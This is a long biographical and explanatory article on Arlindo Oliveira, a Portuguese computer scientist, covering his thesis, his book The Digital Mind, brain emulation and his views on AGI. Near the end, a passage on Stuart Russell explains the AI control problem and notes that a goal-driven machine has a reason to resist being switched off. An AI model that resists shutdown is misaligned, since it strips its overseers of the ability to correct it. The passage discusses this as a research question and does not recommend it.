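# Arlindo Oliveira on digital minds, AGI and the risks of superintelligence

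## Oliveira's career and the ideas his views rest on

Arlindo Oliveira is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on machine learning and writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. He teaches at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and is president of INESC, a Portuguese research institute for computing and systems engineering. In *The Digital Mind* (2017) he asked whether a computer could have a mind. Since then he has spoken often about how soon machines might match human intelligence, how dangerous that would be and what governments should do about it. He is one of the experts Portuguese journalists consult. In September 2026 the public broadcaster, RTP, interviewed him about recent incidents with AI agents, which are programs that can take actions themselves to carry out tasks, for example on the internet. RTP's *Investigador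 português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026) described him as the former president of Técnico.

### Career

Oliveira earned an undergraduate degree in electrical and computer engineering at Técnico in 1986 and a master's there in 1989. He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, on a Fulbright fellowship and finished his doctorate in 1994. These dates come from the *Curriculum Vitae* that Caixa Geral de Depósitos, a state-owned bank, issued for him as a member of its board.

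In 2000 he joined the board of INESC-ID, INESC's research and development institute in Lisbon, and he chaired it from 2004 to 2009. During those years he also chaired the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence and, briefly, Técnico's computer science department. He was president of Técnico, an engineering school, from 2012 to 2019, and *The Digital Mind* came out during that time. He became president of INESC around the end of 2020 and still holds the post.

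Oliveira was a visiting professor at MIT, as the Lisbon Academy of Sciences' *Arlindo L. Oliveira* and other profiles confirm, and MIT Press published *The Digital Mind*. Mentions of MIT in his biographies are easy to misread as meaning he studied there, but he has no MIT degree.

For a 2017 talk, Oliveira listed his research interests as computational biology, machine learning, computer architecture, and algorithms and complexity. Some of his work is quite applied, such as a 2018 comparison he co-wrote of methods for predicting stroke damage from brain scans. He is a specialist in how learning systems work, so his views on that carry more weight than his views on consciousness or on when some future machine will arrive. He speaks on those subjects as a well-informed scientist outside his own research, as do most people who discuss them.

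By May 2026 Oliveira had published five books. One of them, *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2025), came with a chatbot that answers questions on his behalf. *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI*, an INESC-ID article about the launch, quotes the chatbot rather than Oliveira and openly says so. Anyone collecting his statements therefore has to check whether a quotation comes from him or from the chatbot.

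### The thesis: choosing the shortest description

In his Berkeley dissertation, *Inductive Learning by Selection of Minimal Complexity Representations*, supervised by Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Oliveira (1994) studied how to infer accurate classification rules from examples. A program receives a set of cases, each with some attributes and the correct label, and has to produce a rule that will label new cases correctly. But many rules fit any finite set of cases, including one that only memorises them. Such a rule will usually do badly on new cases, a problem machine-learning researchers call over-fitting.

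To choose among the candidates Oliveira used the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen had proposed in 1978. It turns Occam's razor (prefer the simpler explanation) into arithmetic. Imagine that a colleague has all the cases but none of the labels, and you want to send the labels in as short a message as possible. You could send a rule, plus a list of the cases that the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, in *Using the Minimum Description Length Principle to Infer Reduced Ordered Decision Graphs*, a later paper that grew out of the same work, wrote the total as

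$$d_g + d_d,$$

where $d_g$ is the length of the rule in bits and $d_d$ the length of the list of exceptions. If the rule gets $k$ cases wrong out of $m$, then

$$d_d = \log_2 m + \log_2 \binom{m}{k}.$$

The first term accounts for stating how many exceptions there are, and the second for identifying which $k$ cases they are out of all possible sets of $k$ cases.

A small example with invented numbers uses 64 past loans, each with the borrower's answers to eight yes/no questions and a label, "repaid" or "not repaid". To keep the sums easy, each question in a rule takes 7 bits to encode, though the paper's coding scheme is finer.

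- Rule A asks a single question, whether the borrower had a steady job, and gets 63 of the 64 loans right. The rule costs 7 bits. The one exception costs 6 + 6 = 12 bits. Total: 19 bits.
- Rule B asks the same question and three more, which happen to isolate the one odd loan, and gets all 64 right. The rule costs 28 bits, and announcing that there are no exceptions costs 6. Total: 34 bits.

Rule A is the better choice under this principle, even though it is less accurate on the existing data. The longer rule's three extra questions add 21 bits and save only 6, which suggests that they describe a quirk of one borrower that won't recur. But the principle doesn't always favor the shorter rule. If Rule A got four loans wrong, its total would rise to about 32 bits, still slightly below the longer rule's. With five errors, its total would be about 36 bits, and the longer rule would be better. Enough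 exceptions are evidence of a real pattern, which is then worth including in the rule.

When two rules fit the data equally well, their exceptions take equally long to describe, so only the length of the rules matters. That length depends on the language in which a rule is written, which is what "representations" refers to in the thesis title. Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli used the example of a label that is "yes" when attributes 1 and 2 both hold, or when attributes 3 and 4 both hold. A decision tree is a flowchart whose branches never rejoin, so it must test attributes 3 and 4 in two separate places and needs six tests. A decision graph, whose branches can rejoin, needs four. At 7 bits per test, the same rule takes 42 bits as a tree and 28 as a graph. The thesis covered four languages for writing rules: decision graphs, two kinds of logic network, and finite state machines.

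Finding the smallest graph is infeasible in most cases, so the program started from a graph that already worked and improved it through local changes. It removed a question or merged two whenever doing so shortened the total message, even if the graph then made a few more errors on the training data. It stopped when no such change helped, so the result may not be the best possible graph.

Citing a 1994 result by Cullen Schaffer, the two authors accepted that no preference among rules is better than every other on all problems, because whatever a method gains on some problems it must lose on others. They argued only that small graphs were likely to work well for many concepts of practical interest, and ran experiments to support that. The thesis is about classifiers, not minds, but it shows that Oliveira was building learning systems almost two decades before deep learning made the field famous.

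### Posts that give him influence or an interest

Oliveira's curriculum vitae says he served from 2021 to 2024 on the board of outside experts that advises STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. His departmental biography, Instituto Superior Técnico's *Arlindo Oliveira*, still lists the position as current. The panel's 27 members of the Parliament examine the economic, social and environmental effects of new technologies. They decided in July 2020 to appoint outside advisers, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira is a newly appointed member of STOA’s International Advisory*.

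He has also represented Portugal in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that is now part of the OECD, according to an undated profile, Iscte Executive Education's *Arlindo Oliveira*. The post is missing from the biography that accompanied his May 2026 lecture, Academia da Força Aérea's *Impacto das Tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial na Educação*. That biography is too short for the omission to show that he has left, so his current status is unknown.

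His closest involvement with policy has been in Portugal. From July to December 2023 he was general coordinator of the country's strategies for AI, data and "Web 3.0". In January 2025 the government made him chair of a four-person committee of specialists for the National Artificial Intelligence Agenda, Portugal's plan for developing and using AI. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Técnico professor chairs advisory committee for artificial intelligence* describes the job as advising on drafting the agenda and carrying it out, and ensuring good practice in the development of large language models such as AMALIA, a Portuguese model.

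It is unclear whether the committee still has much to do. The government approved the agenda in December 2025 and published it in January 2026. In Presidência do Conselho de Ministros' *Resolução do Conselho de Ministros n.º 2/2026* (2026), ministers credited the committee with contributing to the text but assigned a different body, the council for digital matters in public administration, to monitor the agenda's measures. The May 2026 biography does not mention the chairmanship.

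The committee also shows how small Portugal's AI community is. Técnico researchers contribute to AMALIA, the model whose development Oliveira's committee was to oversee. Two of the other three members represented publicly funded AI consortia in which INESC-ID takes part. Oliveira was advising the state on a field in which his own institutions compete for money, though a country of ten million people would struggle to find expert advisers without such ties.

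Oliveira also has business roles. He is a non-executive director of Caixa Geral de Depósitos, according to the May 2026 biography. He advises a large law firm on innovation, sits on the digital economy board of Portugal's main business confederation, and belongs to an AI forum run by the motorway company Brisa. In 2019 and 2020 he advised two venture capital firms. His most direct interest is in the AI company Neural Shift, which his curriculum vitae does not mention. In a 2023 declaration of interests to the European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism, he named himself as the company's founder, dated his involvement from 2021, and said that he was by then on its advisory board.

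None of these firms builds the most powerful AI models, so he has no obvious stake in whether people believe in superintelligence. But he does have connections to organisations that buy, sell or finance AI. Those connections are more relevant to weighing his views on regulation, or on how fast companies should adopt the technology, than his views on minds.

### The terms

In Oliveira's thesis, a program found explicit, logical rules in data. The work therefore draws on both sides of an old division in AI, between symbolic methods and learning from data. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and the computer reasons from them. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked this way, and some could suggest medical diagnoses under tightly controlled conditions. The symbolic approach did well at proving theorems and playing chess, but badly at recognising a face, which a small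 child can do.

In statistical learning, people supply examples and the computer extracts the pattern. Oliveira (2025) used two diagrams to contrast this with traditional programming in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk in May 2025. In traditional programming, the computer takes an input and a program and produces an output, while in machine learning it takes inputs and outputs and produces a program. Statistical learning includes deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and the language models behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word of a text.

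Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks people can. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In the same slides, Oliveira described AGI as human-level intelligence, with flexibility, adaptability and "open-ended possibilities". This description doesn't provide a test, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and any forecast of its date is just as vague.

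Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine", in a passage that Oliveira put on one of his last slides. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. The process that drives it, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good attached a condition, that the first such machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

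Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't establish how fast that improvement would be. If the first round of redesign takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits inside two years, which can fairly be called an explosion. But if the problems get harder exactly as fast as the designers get better, every round takes a year and improvement continues at a steady pace. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

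Whole brain emulation, a different route to a thinking machine, would record the structure of a particular brain, model how its cells affect one another, and run the model on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. "Mind uploading" is the same idea applied to a person. In principle, engineers could copy intelligence accurately without understanding it. But regarding the result as a mind requires accepting substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how information is processed and not on the material that processes it. Oliveira's term, digital mind, covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. He was already using it in April 2017, when he wrote of digital minds "either artificial or natural" in the abstract of the talk posted as NOVA LINCS's *Digital Minds* (2021).

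## The Digital Mind, 2017: could a machine have a mind?

When MIT Press published *The Digital Mind* in March 2017, Oliveira thought digital minds were possible and that it was hard to argue they would never exist. The first nine of the book's twelve chapters cover the history of technology, the theory of computing, evolution, cells and the brain, and several of them supply a premise for his conclusion.

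### The argument, and the step that carries it

Oliveira starts from the idea that computers, cells and brains all process information, according to the publisher's summary for The MIT Press Podcast's *The Digital Mind* (2023). A cell uses the instructions in its DNA to build proteins. A neuron combines signals from other neurons and either fires or doesn't.

Oliveira then extends the idea to evolution, which *The Digital Mind* describes as an algorithm that has run for more than four billion years on DNA sequences instead of bits in a computer's memory. An algorithm is a procedure that can be followed without insight. Evolution's procedure is to copy with occasional errors and keep whatever survives, and it eventually produced the human brain. So a process with no understanding of minds can produce them. But every mind evolution has produced is in living cells, so this doesn't show that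 silicon could host one.

For that, Oliveira relies on Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out in the 1930s what computers can and cannot do. He gave a compact version in a June 2018 talk to an audience he took to be mostly lawyers, Oliveira (2018), in *Inteligência Artificial*. With the step he left unstated added as the fourth line, it runs:

1. Any computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough memory and time.
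2. The human brain is a computer.
3. So a machine can carry out any computation that a brain does.
4. A mind depends on how information is processed, not on the material that processes it.
5. So a machine can have a mind.

Turing proved the claim about computers, at least for idealised ones with unlimited memory, but the claim about the brain is a hypothesis. Oliveira asserted it in the talk and told his listeners they could look up the mathematical complications elsewhere. The hypothesis would be false if the brain relied on some physical process that no computer can imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it does, though few neuroscientists agree with him.

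The fourth line is substrate independence, and the conclusion depends on it. Someone can accept that a computer could reproduce every calculation in a brain and still deny that the result would have a mind. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated brain need not feel anything. The usual reply is that simulating some things does produce the real thing. A computer simulating a pocket calculator, for example, produces real sums. The disagreement is over whether a mind is more like arithmetic or more like rain, and neither side has an experiment that would settle it. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, called the computational theory of mind plausible but thought that optimism about brain emulation might be misplaced, and he favoured a biological account of consciousness.

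Oliveira replies that no one has identified an obstacle. In the 2018 talk he said that only the limits of present technology prevent people from copying a brain. *Inteligência Artificial*, by Russell, Domingos and colleagues, records that in a 2019 essay he answered the related objection that intelligence requires a body by suggesting that the brain may not be the only possible support for an intelligence capable of art and science. These are good replies to someone who doubts that machines could ever do what people do, but they don't answer Searle, who could accept that a machine might write a symphony and still doubt that it would experience hearing one.

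Philosophers who defend substrate independence have a better reply to him. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, so you still report that you feel fine. It's hard to name the chip at which your experience would vanish, or to believe that it would fade without your noticing. The thought experiment makes substrate independence more plausible but doesn't prove it, since it assumes that a chip could copy everything relevant about a neuron.

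### Three routes to a digital mind

Oliveira describes three ways to build such a mind. Synthetic intelligences, as he calls them, are programs designed without trying to copy a brain. Neuromorphic systems are hardware that borrows the brain's general design, with circuits that behave somewhat like neurons and synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other). Whole brain emulation copies one particular brain. The table of contents, as reproduced by the Estonian bookseller Kriso, gives synthetic intelligences nine pages, emulation eight and neuromorphic systems three.

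The synthetic route relies mainly on machine learning. In the 2018 talk, Oliveira explained its appeal with the example of a self-driving car. Nobody had managed to write a driving program by hand, though it looks easy because the input is a camera image and the output is only two numbers, the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals. A learning system can learn to drive from recordings of people driving. He added that nobody knew how to build a system with the flexibility of a human brain, and he declined to predict when anyone would.

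He also took this route seriously because he saw the brain itself as "a very sophisticated statistical machine" that improves its owner's chances of survival. He made this argument at the end of the book's chapter on intelligent machines, and he still makes the comparison, according to INESC-ID's *In the Media*. If he is right, a program that learns from data already does the same general kind of thing as a brain, though crudely.

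Oliveira separates the three routes, which are easily confused. Lisa Bellantoni's 2017 review of the book, also titled *The Digital Mind*, for example, described neuromorphic systems as "synthetic digital intelligences capable of whole brain emulation". The routes fail for different reasons. Only emulation requires a brain scan, so slow progress in scanning is not evidence against a mind built by learning. Likewise, the success of language models does not bring mind uploading closer.

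### Copying a brain

In the 2018 talk, Oliveira described how researchers would emulate a brain. They would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software would stack the images and trace every neuron through them to build a three-dimensional model of what he called the brain's "spaghetti". The researchers would then add equations for each neuron's electrical behaviour, some of them decades old, adjust them to fit, and run the model on a computer. Slicing destroys the brain, but he knew of no other method that gave enough detail. He mentioned a company that had offered to preserve people's brains until the technology was ready.

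Bellantoni lists three obstacles from the book: computing power, energy, and researchers' poor understanding of the brain. She describes the first two as purely technical and says that enough processing power might be several decades away.

That is surprising at first, because in the 2018 talk Oliveira said that an ordinary modern processor already had about the raw capacity of a human brain. He based this on a comparison that the mathematician John von Neumann made in 1958. The processor has about a billion transistors, each switching about a billion times a second. The brain has about a million times as many synapses as the processor has transistors, but each works about a million times more slowly:

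$$\text{processor: } 10^{9} \times 10^{9} = 10^{18} \text{ events per second}$$

$$\text{brain: } 10^{15} \times 10^{3} = 10^{18} \text{ events per second}$$

The totals match, but one transistor switching does far less than one synapse passing on a signal. Oliveira himself said the match was no help, because nobody knows how the brain processes information and researchers have to rely on inefficient simulation.

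To illustrate the effect of that inefficiency with an invented figure, suppose that simulating one event at a synapse takes a million transistor switchings. The processor would then need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to simulate one second of brain activity. Keeping up with a living brain would take a million processors. That would create an energy obstacle too, because at 100 watts each the processors would draw 100 megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts.

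Other estimates are much lower. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* cites a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which the best estimates came to around $10^{15}$ operations per second, and compares that to a single high-end graphics processor of 2023. Part of the gap comes from firing rates, since a thousand signals a second is near the maximum for a neuron and most fire far less often. If the low estimate is right, computing power has stopped being much of an obstacle since Oliveira wrote. But that estimate assumes that most of the brain's computation happens at the synapses. If important computation also happens inside each neuron, the requirement could be far higher. The size of the other two obstacles, computing power and energy, depends largely on the third, because nobody can say how much of either an emulation needs without knowing which details of the brain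 it can leave out.

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, shows how serious that obstacle is. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet in 2018 Oliveira said that science was still far from being able to map and simulate even this animal. The wiring was already known, so the main gap was in knowing what each connection does. A map of connections doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or how that changes as the animal learns. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists some other parts of a brain's state, including ion concentrations and the density of receptors at each synapse.

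Brain mapping has advanced a good deal since the book. In October 2024 an international consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Storing a map of it would be feasible. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would fill a little under a petabyte, which a few dozen large hard disks can hold. The difficulty is in slicing, imaging and tracing that much tissue. The same essay calls scanning a human brain feasible but always "a large physical undertaking".

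People who want emulation to succeed are also cautious about when it might. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetimes a monumental task that would require neuroscience to work on an industrial scale. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a 2025 article by a brain scientist at Georgia Tech who fully expects mind uploading to happen one day but wrote that "we're nowhere close". The scientist added that an uploaded brain would need simulated senses and a simulated body, down to a heartbeat.

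### Consciousness, rights and copies

Oliveira gives consciousness ten pages, more than he gives any of the three routes. He presents it as an unsolved problem and surveys the experiments on it, so the book has no test for whether a machine is conscious. It does have one for intelligence, the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden computer. Oliveira said in 2018 that if the judge can't tell which is which, we have to recognise that the computer is intelligent.

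In the book he calls this test unbiased, yet Bellantoni reports that he finds its traditional versions anthropocentric. Both descriptions can be right, because the judge can't mark the machine down for being a machine, but the test still measures resemblance to people. A very different kind of mind would fail it however intelligent it was, so failing shows very little, although passing is evidence of intelligence. Neither result is direct evidence about whether the machine has experiences, and in 2024 Oliveira held that language models lack consciousness despite their fluency.

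According to Bellantoni, Oliveira expects digital minds to have experiences radically unlike ours. She adds that as they teach themselves, their ways of thinking may become as mysterious as our own. This makes it hard to decide how to treat them. People usually judge whether an animal is in pain by comparing its behaviour and nervous system with their own, and both comparisons might fail for a digital mind built from scratch. An emulated person would be easier to judge, because it would at least describe feelings we recognise in familiar ways.

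Oliveira raises the possibility of digital persons with both rights and duties. He told his 2018 audience about a European Parliament report that suggested considering a specific legal status for sufficiently intelligent and autonomous robots. The European Commission had responded about a month earlier and adopted almost none of the report's suggestions. Granting such a legal status wouldn't have required deciding whether robots have minds, since companies are legal persons too. But rights that protect a digital mind for its own sake make sense only if it has interests that others can harm.

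Some of the hardest questions he raises arise because software is easy to copy, pause and restore. He lists eternal life, unlimited duplication and even time travel among the possibilities. A mind could travel to the future by pausing for a century and then resuming, while one restored from an old backup would return to an earlier state, with no memory of anything since. He thought that current law had no obvious solution to many of these problems and that societies would have to deal with them in the coming decades.

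Substrate independence implies that a perfect copy of you would have a mind, but not that the copy would be you. If the scan used to make the copy destroyed your brain, the copy would be the only candidate, and you might seem to have survived. If a gentler scan left you alive, two people would have your memories, and it would be unclear which of them owned your house, was married to your spouse or was responsible for your crimes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. A person called Shriya makes a backup in March and commits a crime in July, and a new Shriya later starts from the backup. She can't remember the crime and might plausibly say that someone else committed it. But if courts accepted that, anyone with a backup could escape punishment by restoring it. Schwitzgebel thinks the age of the backup may matter for promises. Perhaps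 the new Shriya should keep a promise made five months after the backup, but perhaps not one made five years after it.

### The singularity, and partners or rivals

Oliveira left superintelligence to the last chapter, "Speculations", and described the chapter's contents as "far-fetched ideas". It begins with the technological singularity, a hypothetical event that would cause a break in the development of technology. It then covers cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future technology will revive them, and how to deal with intelligences much superior to ours. The section on the dangers of superintelligence is two pages long, compared with five for the section on Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we have never met aliens if the galaxy has many intelligent species.

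Oliveira expected rapid change because of exponential growth. In the 2018 talk he showed a chart of all the transistors ever made. If the number doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold every decade. So the chart looks the same in any decade, almost flat in the past and very steep at the right-hand edge, and people always think that the real change has just begun. This explains well why forecasters underestimate the long run, but it also means that an exponential curve has no special point, so exponential growth alone can't produce a singularity. Oliveira opened the talk with the story of experts in 1898 who feared that horse manure would bury the great cities, just before cars replaced horses. That story is a reason not to extend any curve too confidently, including the one for transistors.

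Good's machine that designs better machines could produce a break, an idea Oliveira presented in the talk as an interesting speculation. He saw little reason to believe that intelligence stops at the human level, although people like to imagine a scale with bacteria at the bottom, cats somewhere above them and humans at the top. A superior intelligence might come from something like Google, with access to all the world's data, or from emulated brains running much faster than living ones. He then asked whether society, perhaps in a distant future, might do better to entrust such systems with regulation and even with setting political goals.

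The publisher's summary raises the question of whether digital minds will be our partners or our rivals, and Oliveira's interviews of the time, listed in Técnico's *In the Media*, suggest both. A December 2017 interview with the newspaper *Jornal i* had a headline about a time when we might be like monkeys to the computers. That same month he talked to *Observador* about how natural and artificial minds could complement each other. In April 2018, under a headline that called digital minds "a sort of insurance for the human race", he discussed with *Jornal de Negócios* the possibility that they were humanity's future and would make interstellar travel possible for our descendants. On that view digital minds would be our heirs more than our partners or rivals, which makes being surpassed sound much less like a defeat. The view is more convincing for emulated people than for a program with no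 human past. Oliveira didn't think that any of this had begun. A November 2017 headline in *Visão* quotes him as saying that the systems of the day "cannot be considered digital minds".

### Reception

Bellantoni, of Albright College in Pennsylvania, highly recommended the book. She found it "eminently readable" and praised its detailed accounts of how neurons and brains work. She thought the strangeness of digital minds was its most intriguing point, and wondered whether denying them personhood would force people to redefine the word. She described Oliveira's claim that minds don't need biology but didn't dispute it, so her review is more useful for learning what the book covers than for judging whether its central premise is true.

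In Portugal the book got plenty of attention, much of it from people close to Oliveira. *Público* printed most of the first chapter the day before the launch of the Portuguese edition, on 24 November 2017. IST Press, Técnico's publishing house, brought out that edition while Oliveira was Técnico's president, and the launch was held at Técnico. Técnico's *The challenging questions raised by the book “Digital Minds” can be read* describes the two speakers as his colleagues and friends. One of them, Mário Figueiredo, advised against reading the book in bed because it would keep people awake. Oliveira joked that he hadn't known it was so good. In December *Diário de Notícias* ran a review by João Céu e Silva titled "The colonization of man by artificial intelligence", a more ominous reading than the launch had given the book. A second Portuguese edition, *Mentes digitais, a ciência redefinindo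 a humanidade*, followed in 2018.

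## 2019 to 2024: AGI as a distant prospect, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Oliveira's next book was *Inteligência Artificial*, an essay for general readers published by the Francisco Manuel dos Santos Foundation. He wrote it in 2017 and 2018, according to INESC-ID, and launched it at Técnico around the end of January 2019, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT. More than 200 scientists and academics attended, according to Azevedo in *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial*, an interview with Oliveira for the weekly newspaper *Expresso*.

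Much of the book is a history of intelligence. Oliveira told Azevedo that this was the best way to avoid a short-term view of AI, because it let him ask why intelligence appeared, what it is now and how artificial intelligence might replace it. In a passage later quoted by the magazine *Mais Educativa*, he called humans the most intelligent species known, the product of billions of years of evolution, and said it was no surprise that they would try to exceed their own limits by building intelligent systems. On this view, AI continues a process that evolution began. He wrote that AIs would be not only our partners in building the society of the future but also, "in a way", our descendants.

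The qualification matters because a program inherits no genes. A learning system does get a record of people's behaviour, including habits they might prefer not to pass on. Much of the interview was about these habits.

### Moral rules in systems that learn

Many specialists wanted AI systems to have clear ethical rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Oliveira thought this suited symbolic AI, where a programmer can add another rule. But he said the statistical systems that had largely replaced it had no place to write a rule and impose it, and he compared the problem to squaring the circle.

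His example was a system that selects job applicants. A company gives it a long history of past employees, including their CVs, their characteristics, and whether they did well, won promotion or lost their job. The system learns from these cases to pick the "right" people. No one can insert "do not select on the basis of race" anywhere in that process, and the history may well show that managers did select on that basis.

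An obvious fix is to delete race from the data, but an invented example shows why this often fails. Suppose that two equally large and equally qualified groups applied for jobs, and managers hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The company deletes the group label but keeps postcodes. Nine in ten people in group A live in the north of the city, and nine in ten in group B live in the south. The hiring rates by area are then

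$$\text{north: } 0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 57\%$$

$$\text{south: } 0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 33\%$$

A system that reproduces these rates will favour northerners, hiring about 55% of group A and 35% of group B. Roughly two thirds of the original gap remains, even though a person's group is not one of the system's inputs. With more clues, such as schools and hobbies, the system could reproduce nearly all of the gap.

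Oliveira was too strict in saying that there was no place for a rule. Researchers were already changing the goal of training itself. Instead of only minimising $E$, the system's errors in matching past decisions, they could have it minimise

$$E + \lambda\,|r_A - r_B|,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of each group that it selects and $\lambda$ sets how much a gap between them counts. This does push the system away from the old pattern. But it controls a ratio across many people, while the ban Oliveira had in mind concerns the reason for each decision. Someone also has to choose which ratio to equalise. If half of one group and a third of the other are qualified, a system can't select equal shares of both groups and also select exactly the qualified people.

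Language models made it possible for developers to write a rule in ordinary words, such as "do not discriminate by race", and have it affect training. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and then learns from the revisions.

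The sentence makes some answers less likely but doesn't block them as a line of code can block an action, so a user with an unusual request may still get them. A model that can recite the principle may also not follow it. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, favoured names associated with some racial groups over others when ranking equally qualified CVs, which is close to Oliveira's example. He had said in 2019 that researchers needed to find ways of combining rules with statistical systems "at least partially", and they have partly succeeded.

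He connected this to the problem of explaining what a system has learned. A company might find that its system never picks candidates with blue eyes and black hair, though nobody intended that. Testing whether a system does its task correctly is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check that the rules it learned are ones people want, or at least, as he put it, that they are good.

### General AI in the 2019 essay

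In June 2019 Oliveira took part in a debate at Culturgest, a Lisbon arts centre. The debate belonged to a series he had helped to curate, and he wrote an essay for the accompanying booklet on whether AGI was science fiction or a future reality.

Oliveira began with Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer and concluded in 1843 that computers could only carry out their programs and would never create anything new. He also cited Turing, who concluded in 1950 that intelligent machines were possible in principle. Oliveira thought the discussion had not advanced much since then and was still "purely philosophical".

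Oliveira called the AI systems of 2019 a kind of idiot savant, very good at one task and helpless outside it. He gave the example of a program that finds cancer in scans but doesn't understand what a diagnosis means for the patient, feels no empathy and doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. He said it "does not feel, does not think, does not reason", and that the same was true of the other systems of the day.

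Oliveira considered it perfectly possible that AGI would never exist, and that people would have only specialised systems for decades or even centuries. It wasn't obvious to him which path led to AGI, or that anyone should pursue it. But he didn't rule it out. In his view, a machine that could rediscover relativity or write *Os Lusíadas*, Portugal's national epic, was unthinkable at the time, but a century earlier people had lacked even the concepts needed to discuss transistors or the internet. He thought something then impossible might become possible within ten years and exist within twenty.

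The comparison with transistors shows that not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that nobody ever will. It doesn't show how likely AGI is, since people a century ago also failed to foresee many things that still don't exist. But Oliveira argued that even a remote chance of AGI deserved special attention because its effects on society and the economy would be so great. He added that Good's intelligence explosion was "not absurd". His range of twenty years to never is compatible with almost any outcome, so the essay gave readers little help in deciding how urgently to prepare.

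It also didn't say what form the special attention should take. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was much more specific in an interview in the same booklet. He asked how people could ensure that machines more powerful than themselves never have power over them. He thought this was possible, but only by replacing AI's current technical approach.

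The two men mostly agreed about how close AGI was. Russell thought that people were probably mistaken to see the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign that machines were suddenly much nearer to surpassing human intelligence. He said that deep-learning models, in a very real sense, "know nothing". He still wanted work on control, because he saw the underlying fault, a badly chosen fixed goal, in existing systems. Social networks had given their algorithms the goal of getting clicks, and the algorithms had spread discord, probably without anyone intending it. A more capable machine with a badly chosen goal would do more damage.

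Russell's alternative, set out later that year in his book *Human Compatible*, is a machine that is unsure what people want and has to learn it from them. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action would help its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. If it acts, the expected benefit is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it switches itself off, the benefit is zero. If it waits, and the owner stops it only when the action would be harmful, the expected benefit is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot's best choice is to leave the owner in charge of the switch. A robot certain of its goal would gain nothing by waiting. The argument holds only if the owner can recognise a harmful action, and it weakens as the robot becomes more confident.

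Oliveira listed "motivations of their own" among the features that truly intelligent systems would have and current ones lacked, and he saw their absence as a sign of how far research still had to go. Russell, by contrast, wanted to design such motivations out, because he thought it would be extremely dangerous to build an AGI that could come up with new goals unrelated to what people wanted from it. A machine with no feelings about being switched off can still be dangerous, because if it has a goal and understands that it can't achieve it while off, it has a reason to resist.

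Russell differed from Oliveira in more than how much he worried about machines taking over. He was more optimistic about solving the control problem than about stopping malicious people from using AI, citing the weak response to computer viruses and cybercrime. He also feared that people who handed the management of civilisation to machines would lose the incentive to learn how to run it. In his 2018 talk, Oliveira had raised the idea of giving superior systems some political functions mainly as an interesting possibility.

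### ChatGPT and what it lacked

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years after Oliveira's book. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira featured in radio program on Artificial Intelligence* describes his appearance soon afterwards on Rádio Renascença, where he discussed ChatGPT's computational nature and reach. At an alumni debate on 19 April, almost certainly in 2023, he spoke of an "AI boom". Another speaker, the head of the translation company Unbabel, called ChatGPT an evolution that seems like a revolution, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Técnico alumni event focused on the debate of artificial intelligence*.

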